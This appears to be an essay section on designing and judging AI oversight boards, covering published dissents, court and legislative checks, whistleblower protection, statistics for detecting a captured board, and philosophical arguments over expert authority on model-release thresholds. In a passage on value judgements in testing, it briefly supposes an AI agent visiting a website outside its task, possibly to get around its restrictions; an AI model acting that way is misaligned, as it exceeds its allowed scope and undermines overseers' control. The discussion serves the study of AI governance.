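Dissents show readers how close a decision was and which arguments the majority rejected. The Oversight Board describes minority views but does not name the members who hold them. This protects dissenters from pressure but stops readers from comparing members' votes with their interests. The Bank of England names the members who voted each way on interest rates. An AI body could publish the vote count at once and the names a year later, when there is no longer a reason to pressure members over the release they reviewed.

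Courts can check that a public body stayed within its powers, followed its own procedures and had evidence for its conclusion. These checks don't require judges to decide whether a model is safe, which they rarely know enough to do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary, and they usually send the matter back to the agency to decide again. A company's own board is harder to challenge because the public normally has no right to sue over its decisions. The company could solve this by making its promises enforceable by a state attorney general.

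A legislature can call the body's members to testify, in private where necessary, but it should not be able to change an individual decision. The legislature should also ask whether the body has enough people to do its job, because lawmakers may themselves be responsible for a poor record. America's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of whom was identified as a technologist. Vacancies had often stopped it from operating. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* counts only eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments since the board's creation.

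The body's mandate also needs regular review because AI changes quickly, but a review gives members a reason to please whoever conducts it. To reduce this pressure, the charter should fix the review dates years in advance, perhaps at five-year intervals, and the body should continue unchanged unless the reviewers find a good reason to alter it. Any change should take effect only after the current members' terms end. The companies the body oversees should be able to give evidence to the reviewers but not vote.

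Finally, employees need a safe way to report what the body has missed. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer whose job does not include safety may not have the same protection if she discovers a danger by accident. Contracts can also silence people. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements.

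The oversight body's own staff need similar protection. If a board's chair suppresses a tester's report, the tester should be able to take it to an outside auditor or a legislative committee without losing her job.

### What a record without refusals shows

A body may have good rules on paper and still approve everything it receives, so outsiders should also look at how often it refuses. Suppose a sound board would block one release in ten and a captured board one in a hundred. A board has reviewed twelve releases and blocked none. If its decisions are independent of one another, the probability of this record is:

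- for a sound board, 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28 percent
- for a captured board, 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 89 percent

The record is therefore about three times as likely if the board is captured as if it is sound. The chance of capture also depends on what one believed before seeing the record, so this ratio alone does not imply a three-in-four chance. Someone who thought capture and soundness equally likely should now put the chance of capture at about 76 percent, while someone who began at 20 percent should raise it to about 44 percent.

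The evidence becomes stronger as approvals accumulate:

| Releases reviewed, none blocked | Probability if sound | Probability if captured | Ratio in favour of capture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 53% | 94% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 28% | 89% | 3.1 |
| 25 | 7% | 78% | 10.8 |
| 32 | 3% | 72% | 21.1 |

A sound board has about a 38 percent chance of blocking exactly one of twelve releases, compared with about 11 percent for a captured board, so a single refusal is evidence of soundness by a ratio of 3.5 to one.

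These figures depend heavily on how many releases deserve blocking. If the developer is careful and a sound board would block only one release in fifty, the probability that such a board approves all twelve rises to 78 percent, and its record would look much like a captured board's. Releases are also not fully independent, so twelve small updates to the same model provide much less evidence than twelve new models.

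### Why the record can mislead

Boards often object in private. Suppose a sound board objects to 10% of releases, but the company fixes the problem before a formal vote in 90% of those cases. The board then blocks only 1% of releases, the same rate as the captured board in the example, so outsiders can't distinguish the two by counting formal blocks. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has said that the committee can request delays, but not whether it has ever halted a release, so outsiders lack the data even to start this calculation for the committee.

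A company may also withdraw a model early because it expects the board to refuse. The more developers fear a board, the fewer bad models they will submit, so a very effective board might approve every model it reviews. A weak board could have the same record because nobody at the company worries about what it thinks.

Selective reporting weakens the inference further. If each block had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the probability of seeing no blocks in twelve releases would be 54 percent for a sound board and 94 percent for a captured one. The ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.7. A company might also publicise one refusal of a minor product and say nothing about the major releases that its board approved too easily.

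Boards could repair most of these weaknesses by publishing better records:

| Weakness | Record to publish |
|---|---|
| Private objections | The board's first written opinion on each model, the conditions it set and what the company changed |
| Early withdrawals | Every model the company submitted, including those it withdrew, with dates and reasons |
| Selective reporting | A numbered entry for every review, on a fixed timetable, whatever the outcome |
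| Unknown number of dangerous models | The results of repeat tests by outsiders, and any serious incidents after release |

An AI board could publish a short, numbered entry within 90 days of each review, so that readers would notice if one were missing. It could hold back dangerous technical details for longer. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling the first patient so that drug companies could not hide trials that failed. An outside auditor should compare the board's entries with the company's own log of releases, including models that only its employees use, because a company could avoid a refusal by never submitting a model for review.

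If a board were judged only by how often it refuses models, it could look independent by blocking harmless ones. Outside testers should re-examine a random sample of the models it blocked as well as those it approved. If they usually confirm its refusals, and the models it approved rarely turn out to be dangerous, the board has earned more trust than one that simply refuses often.

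## Testing the claim that experts can serve the general interest

Rules on conflicts of interest, appointment and pay aim to free experts from other people's control. Behind these rules is a belief that experts who are free will serve everyone. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. There is a public interest in how AI is developed.
2. Suitable institutions can make experts pursue it.
3. Experts can identify it better than other people.
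4. Experts may therefore decide for everyone.

Philosophers, economists and political scientists have attacked every step, mostly in debates that long predate AI. If step 2 fails, better rules on pay and appointment will achieve little. If step 3 or 4 fails, even a perfectly honest body should have narrower powers than its designers may want.

### Whether there is one public interest

Almost everyone would lose from a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help, so a body that prevents one plainly serves a public interest. But people's interests differ on how much to give up for safety. A patient with an incurable cancer may gain from faster AI development, while an illustrator may lose her income to it.

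Counting people's preferences does not always produce an answer either. Suppose a third of the public prefers free release of AI models to licensing, and licensing to a ban. Another third prefers licensing to a ban, and a ban to free release. The rest want a ban, but would choose free release over licensing because they think licences protect big companies. Two-thirds then prefer free release to licensing, two-thirds licensing to a ban, and two-thirds a ban to free release. Whichever policy an expert chose in the public's name, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

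A body mandated to prevent mass deaths can more convincingly claim to serve a shared interest than one mandated to make AI "beneficial".

### Hegel's universal class and Marx's reply

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made the classic case that officials can serve the general interest. His *Philosophy of Right* (1820) divides society into farmers, business people and a "universal class" of civil servants, who look after the interests of the whole community. In Hegel's account, civil servants live on private means or a state salary, so they don't have to earn a living from land or trade, and they can satisfy their private interests by doing their public work.

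Hegel thought officials would need more than a salary to serve the general interest. He wanted the state to choose them for their proven ability and let them keep their posts only while they did their duty. Their superiors would supervise them, and self-governing trade and town bodies would check them from below. He also expected education to make officials fair-minded, and a large state to weaken the influence of family ties and personal hatreds. Much of this would fit easily into a modern proposal for an independent agency.

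In 1843 Karl Marx copied out these paragraphs and answered them one by one in his *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*. He thought Hegel had described the bureaucracy partly as it was and partly as its officials saw it. According to Marx, officials come to treat the aims of their own offices as the aims of the state. Hegel hoped that a secure post would free officials from private interests, but in Marx's account it gives them a private interest in advancement, and the state's purpose becomes, for the individual official, "a pursuit of higher posts, the building of a career".

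Marx also described how officials in a hierarchy can deceive one another. Senior officials rely on junior ones for the details, while junior officials assume that senior ones understand the whole. They all see publication as a betrayal, so they keep their work secret, and the secrecy protects them. An AI testing institute could fail in this way if its director never read the test logs and the testers who did assumed that someone above them had worked out what the logs meant.

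Marx offered no evidence about how often officials behave like this. A career can also reward honest work, as it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat who earned more for accurate readings. Marx's solution was to abolish bureaucracy by making the general interest truly each person's own, which offers little guidance for setting up an agency. But he was right that a salary and an examination do not remove an official's private interests.

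### Niskanen's budget-seeking officials

The American economist William Niskanen turned a similar suspicion into a mathematical model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, reputation, power and the ability to make changes tend to grow with it. The legislature pays one sum for the bureau's whole output, so the bureau can make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Moe explain that the bureau in this model also has an effective monopoly on information about the true cost of its work.

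In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of a public service is worth about 200 to the public, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The average cost per unit starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 with each unit. Competing suppliers would produce 100 units, which cost 10,000 and are worth 15,000, so the public gains 5,000. A bureau would produce about 167 units, with a total cost and total value of about 19,400 each. The public would get two-thirds more of the service but lose the entire 5,000 gain. The bureau's suppliers do well, so they have a reason to lobby for the bureau.

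Applied to AI, Niskanen's model predicts that a testing institute will run more tests than are worth paying for. If its budget also grows when people are alarmed, it has a reason to describe its results in alarming terms. This bias runs in the opposite direction from capture by industry. Niskanen thought that even officials who mainly wanted to improve the world would seek bigger budgets, because money would help them do it.

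Niskanen later revised part of his model. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer 2013), an obituary by one of his former students, recounts that in 1975 he changed what officials maximize from the total budget to the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. Civil service rules stop officials from pocketing this gap, so they take it in other ways, such as managing their staff less strictly. Niskanen also accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's work, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, objects that running a bureau with a large budget is not the same as controlling the money.

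The evidence for the original model is weak. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared two sets of its predictions with existing research and found support for neither. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (Burke, 2006) reports that most later tests also showed the model's limits, though Weimer calls the overall record mixed.

Surveys of officials support the same conclusion. Government Executive (2002) describes research by the political scientist Julie Dolan, who compared the views of senior federal officials with those of the public in 1996 and 1997. The officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10 percent of the officials wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with 47 percent of the public. Even officials at the health department wanted less spending than the public did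 on health care, child care and AIDS research, which were their own department's responsibility.

*Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) found that some heads of American state agencies wanted rapid growth, but a substantial proportion wanted none. *From Maximizing to Minimizing* (Arapis and Bowling, 2020) analysed about 9,500 responses from state administrators between 1974 and 2008 and also found a notable number who did not want their agency or the state's budget to grow.

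These surveys recorded what officials said they wanted, and Arapis and Bowling warn that actual budget requests may differ. The officials Dolan surveyed also knew more than the public about how much the government already spent. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that every official is trying to expand their agency. Arapis and Bowling found that governors, client groups and budget rules all influenced what administrators wanted. This supports a modest version of step 2, in which institutions can change officials' aims without turning officials into a universal class. A multi-year budget would suit an AI testing institute as well as a licensing agency, because the institute would then neither gain nor lose money by reporting a danger.

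### How much evidence is enough

*Marx's Democratization of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* points out that Marx attacked the officials' motives but never questioned Hegel's assumption that they would know enough to regulate society for everyone's benefit. Even experts with perfect motives might not know what the public interest requires.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner identified a kind of decision that factual knowledge cannot settle. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner argued that we need much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive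 risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

The argument applies directly to the release of an AI model. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost society 100 units of harm, delaying a safe one would cost 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of releasing it is 100p, and the expected cost of delaying it is 5(1 − p). Delay is the better choice when:

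100p > 5(1 − p), or p > 5/105, which is about 4.8 percent

In general, the threshold is the cost of a needless delay divided by the sum of the two costs. Now suppose that three experts study the same test results and agree that the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous:

| Expert | Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Cost of delaying a safe model | Delay if the chance of danger exceeds | Decision at 10 percent |
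|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | Delay |
| B | 100 | 25 | 20% | Release |
| C | 1,000 | 25 | 2.4% | Delay |

Expert B may be thinking of patients who would wait longer for new drugs, and Expert C of a disaster that would be hard to reverse. The experts disagree about how much harm each error would do and how much that harm matters, but none of them has a conflict of interest or has misread the evidence. Research might narrow their disagreement about the amount of harm, but a degree in machine learning does not qualify anyone to decide how many more months patients should wait in exchange for a given reduction in the risk of disaster.

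The formula simplifies real decisions. Models vary in how dangerous they are, and a delay can be worth more than the formula implies because it gives testers time to learn more. The formula also puts deaths, lost income and lost freedom on a single scale, which many people would reject. But a body that rejects the scale still has to decide how much evidence of danger justifies a delay.

### Value judgements inside the tests

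Value judgements also affect the evidence before it reaches the people who decide. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives the example of a 1978 study in which scientists gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

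If a scientist counts doubtful slides as cancer, dioxin may look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation. Counting them as healthy could leave people exposed. Such judgments had practical effects in the 1990s, when an industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

AI evaluators make similar choices. If an agent visits a website outside its assigned task, someone has to label this as a mistake or as an attempt to get around its restrictions. A finding that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous may depend on hundreds of such labels, and the board that receives this number may never see the labels.

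Douglas thinks scientists may let their values help determine how much evidence a claim needs, but must never let values take the place of evidence. For example, an evaluator may reasonably require more tests of a model that can answer detailed questions about viruses, but she must not record a failed test as a pass because she hopes the model will cure diseases.

### Whether experts can just report the odds

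An obvious response is for experts to report the 10 percent and let someone else choose the threshold. Jeffrey (1956) gave the classic version of this reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, where he held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to others.

Rudner had already considered this idea. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and so has decided that the evidence for that number is good enough. Douglas agrees, and adds that relying on such estimates moves the value judgement to an earlier step, where it is harder to discuss.

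This objection is less damaging if experts report a range. Suppose they put the chance of danger between 6 and 15 percent. The whole range is above Expert A's threshold and below Expert B's, so both can decide without a more exact number. A range of 3 to 30 percent would settle neither decision. The experts also have to choose how wide to make the range, and a very cautious group could make it too wide to be useful.

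Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* argues that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by stating their uncertainties openly and wording their findings carefully. His example is the IPCC. John's *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* (2015) rejects this defence. The panel's 2007 report shows how difficult careful wording can be. Its main ranges for sea-level rise left out rapid future changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists did not understand them well enough. The report explained the omission, but a planner who used only the headline numbers could still have built a sea wall too low.

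Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion as it applies to government advisers. Advisers have to put what they know into a form that others can use, and practical limits force them to make value judgements. A minister cannot read about everything an evaluator is unsure of, so someone has to decide which doubts to leave out.

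Brown reports in *For Values in Science* a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in the subject that science cannot be free of values, but new defences of value-free science keep appearing. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks philosophers have failed to answer Jeffrey or Isaac Levi, who argued that values are necessary for deciding what to do but not for deciding what to believe. Under Levi's distinction, a scientific panel that only assesses evidence might avoid value judgements, but a lab safety board or a licensing agency could not, because approving a release is a decision about what to do.

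Step 3 is therefore only partly true. Experts can estimate the chance of danger better than other people, and they can limit how much their own values affect the estimate by publishing ranges and assumptions. But they cannot determine from their expertise how to weigh the two errors.

### Drawing the line between science and policy

Someone also has to decide which questions count as factual. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, examined the scientists who advise American regulators. She found that advisers, officials and interest groups negotiate the line between science and policy case by case. Where they draw it affects who has power, because experts answer the questions that count as science, while politicians and the public can take part in those that count as policy.

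One of her cases was Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed banning it as a possible cause of cancer. The agency's scientific advisers judged the studies too weak to support its risk estimate, and the agency dropped the proposal. That judgment was only partly scientific, because it also depended on how much proof one wants before removing a suspected carcinogen from children's food.

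Jasanoff found that some committees produced advice that all sides accepted, often after scientists and officials had worked out together where the line should go, and she did not conclude that governments should do without scientific advice. But her findings give outsiders a reason to look closely at technical labels. When an AI company announces that a model has reached a "high" or "critical" level of danger, someone had to decide where that level begins, even though the label sounds like a measurement. A safety board's reports should separate what testers observed, what they estimated and where someone chose between two possible errors.

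### The case for deciding outside elections

Even if experts knew exactly what the public interest required, they would not automatically have the right to impose it. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but she can't order him to. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Step 4 therefore needs a separate argument, and several political theorists have offered one for particular kinds of decision.

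Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, argued in the 1990s that politicians who face elections find it hard to keep long-term promises. For example, they may cut interest rates before a vote even if this causes inflation later. Voters can be better off if an independent body makes such decisions. But Majone limited this argument to policies that can benefit everyone, and thought that elected majorities should decide policies that take from one group to give to another.

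Preventing an engineered pandemic seems to fit Majone's condition, while deciding who should pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI does not. Deciding whether to release a model falls in between, because a delay protects people if the model is dangerous but withholds benefits from others if it is safe. Majone's argument is strongest when safety brings large, widely shared benefits, and it weakens as the added safety shrinks and the burden on one group grows.

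In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that elected politicians should not draw their own electoral boundaries, because they would benefit from drawing them unfairly. He also favoured keeping criminal sentencing at some distance from politicians, who can win votes by exploiting public anger. A government has a similar conflict of interest when it wants a national company to win an AI race and also has to judge whether that company's models are safe.

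Pettit wanted elected representatives to set an expert body's terms and the public to be able to contest its decisions. He compared the public's role to that of an editor, who doesn't write the text but can challenge it. A lab safety board that keeps its decisions secret fails this test, because the public can't contest decisions it doesn't know about.

The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon treats impartiality as a source of democratic legitimacy alongside elections. In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2008 in French), he points out that an election gives power to a majority, which is only part of the people. An independent authority can represent everyone by making sure that no group, including the majority, receives special treatment. It has to keep earning this legitimacy after its members are appointed, through fair procedures and by showing how it reached its decisions.

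His argument supports having an impartial body apply a rule, but it is less helpful for choosing the rule. A board can treat every developer alike whether the threshold is 5 percent or 20 percent, so impartiality alone cannot determine which threshold is right.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, doubts that a small group of experts knows better. In *Democratic Reason* (2012), she argued that a large and diverse group can outperform a few very able people because its members approach problems in different ways. She drew partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which randomly chosen problem-solvers beat the best individual ones under certain conditions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem was trivial and did not support claims like Landemore's. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, but Experts A and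 B disagree about that.

Landemore's later proposal, in *Open Democracy* (2020), depends less on the theorem. She argued for giving real power to assemblies of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, which elections and expert appointments do not. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objected in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the rest of the public would have to defer blindly to an assembly they had not chosen, much as they would to experts.

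### What citizens' assemblies on AI have done

Several organisations have asked randomly selected people to deliberate about AI. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester ran two citizens' juries, each with 18 members. The jurors compared very accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions with less accurate systems that could. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice.

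These juries decided which failing mattered more in a hospital and which in a court without needing to know how to build an AI system. This contradicts the assumption in step 3 that only experts can make such judgments. An assembly could similarly hear evidence about the harm each error might cause and recommend a threshold for releasing models.

Two later assemblies considered broader questions, but they had no more power and could only make recommendations. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought 11 members of the public to events around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. When Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, 60 randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and wrote a set of messages about the future of AI in Europe.

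AI companies have run their own public consultations. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University organised a forum on AI chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results.

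Organisers can influence an assembly by choosing the question, the briefing papers and the witnesses, and they often help write the conclusions. Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave but not whether Meta should release them. In Anthropic's project, the researchers wrote the opening statements, moderated the ones people added and turned the popular ones into principles. These steps may have been sensible, but each gave the company or its partner some control.

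Governments can steer assemblies too. When 150 French citizens met to discuss climate policy in 2019 and 2020, President Emmanuel Macron's government had already set their goal of cutting emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter", but he rejected some, and the government weakened others.

The wording of a question could easily change the release threshold an assembly chooses, and so could the order of speakers. An assembly might choose 2 percent if it hears first from biosecurity experts and 20 percent if it hears first from cancer patients. People who accept an invitation to spend three weekends discussing AI may also differ from those who decline, even if the organisers balance the group by age and education.

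A legislature could reduce these problems by having experts with opposing views choose the witnesses together and letting members call their own. It could also commission two assemblies from different organisers and compare the results. If one chose 5 percent and the other 20 percent, legislators would know that neither number reliably showed what the public wants.

### AI safety experts and their critics

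Critics have raised all these objections against people who specialise in the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that technical fixes are not enough, and that a much wider range of people should help decide what AI safety means.

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further, arguing that the race to build human-level AI and the fear that it will destroy humanity grew out of the same set of ideologies, which tend to put a distant future ahead of people whom AI harms today. If they are right, safety experts may weigh the two errors in a way that most of the public would not accept. But critics who focus on present harms also have values, careers and funders, so the same argument applies to them.

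The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasts of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no similar past events to count, no well-tested theory predicts the result, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such events correctly.

This criticism matters because, under the release formula, an expert's estimate of harm can decide the outcome regardless of the evidence. If a needless delay does 5 units of harm and an expert puts the harm of a catastrophe at 100,000, the threshold for delay falls to a risk of about 0.005 percent. No current safety test could show that the risk is that low, so this expert would delay every model whatever the tests found.

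In a 2024 essay replying to many of the sceptics, Yoshua Bengio argued that policymakers don't need an exact probability to take a severe risk seriously, and that disagreement among experts is a reason for caution. This is a fair answer to people who treat uncertainty as proof of safety, but he doesn't specify how much caution is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much weaker against narrower estimates, such as how often a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, because testers can measure this repeatedly.

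Many safety experts also deny that they want to decide for everyone. A 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support. Bengio signed both documents. By requiring public support, the signatories of the second statement conceded that scientific agreement alone would not be enough, though they themselves proposed a ban as the starting point.

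### What experts can still claim

A narrower claim holds despite these objections: experts can answer many factual questions about AI better than other people, and it is reasonable to let them apply those answers when others have set the goals and thresholds.

In the earlier example of a ban on models that give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, the legislature could hear from citizens' assemblies and then require a delay whenever the chance that a model gives such help is above 5 percent. The oversight body would define its tests, publish its estimate as a range, and explain the judgements behind it. The release would have to wait if the range were 8 to 15 percent, and could go ahead if it were 1 to 3 percent. If the range were 3 to 8 percent, which spans the threshold, the law would need to specify in advance whether the model stays unreleased or an accountable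 minister decides.

Douglas gives a reason not to make the division too strict. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was extremely small. Hardly anyone outside the project could have thought of this risk. Douglas also warns that scientists may resent outside ethical overseers and think less about the consequences of their own work.

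AI experts may discover a danger that no legislature has considered. They should have a duty to report it and the power to delay a release for a short, fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while elected representatives decide whether to change the rules.
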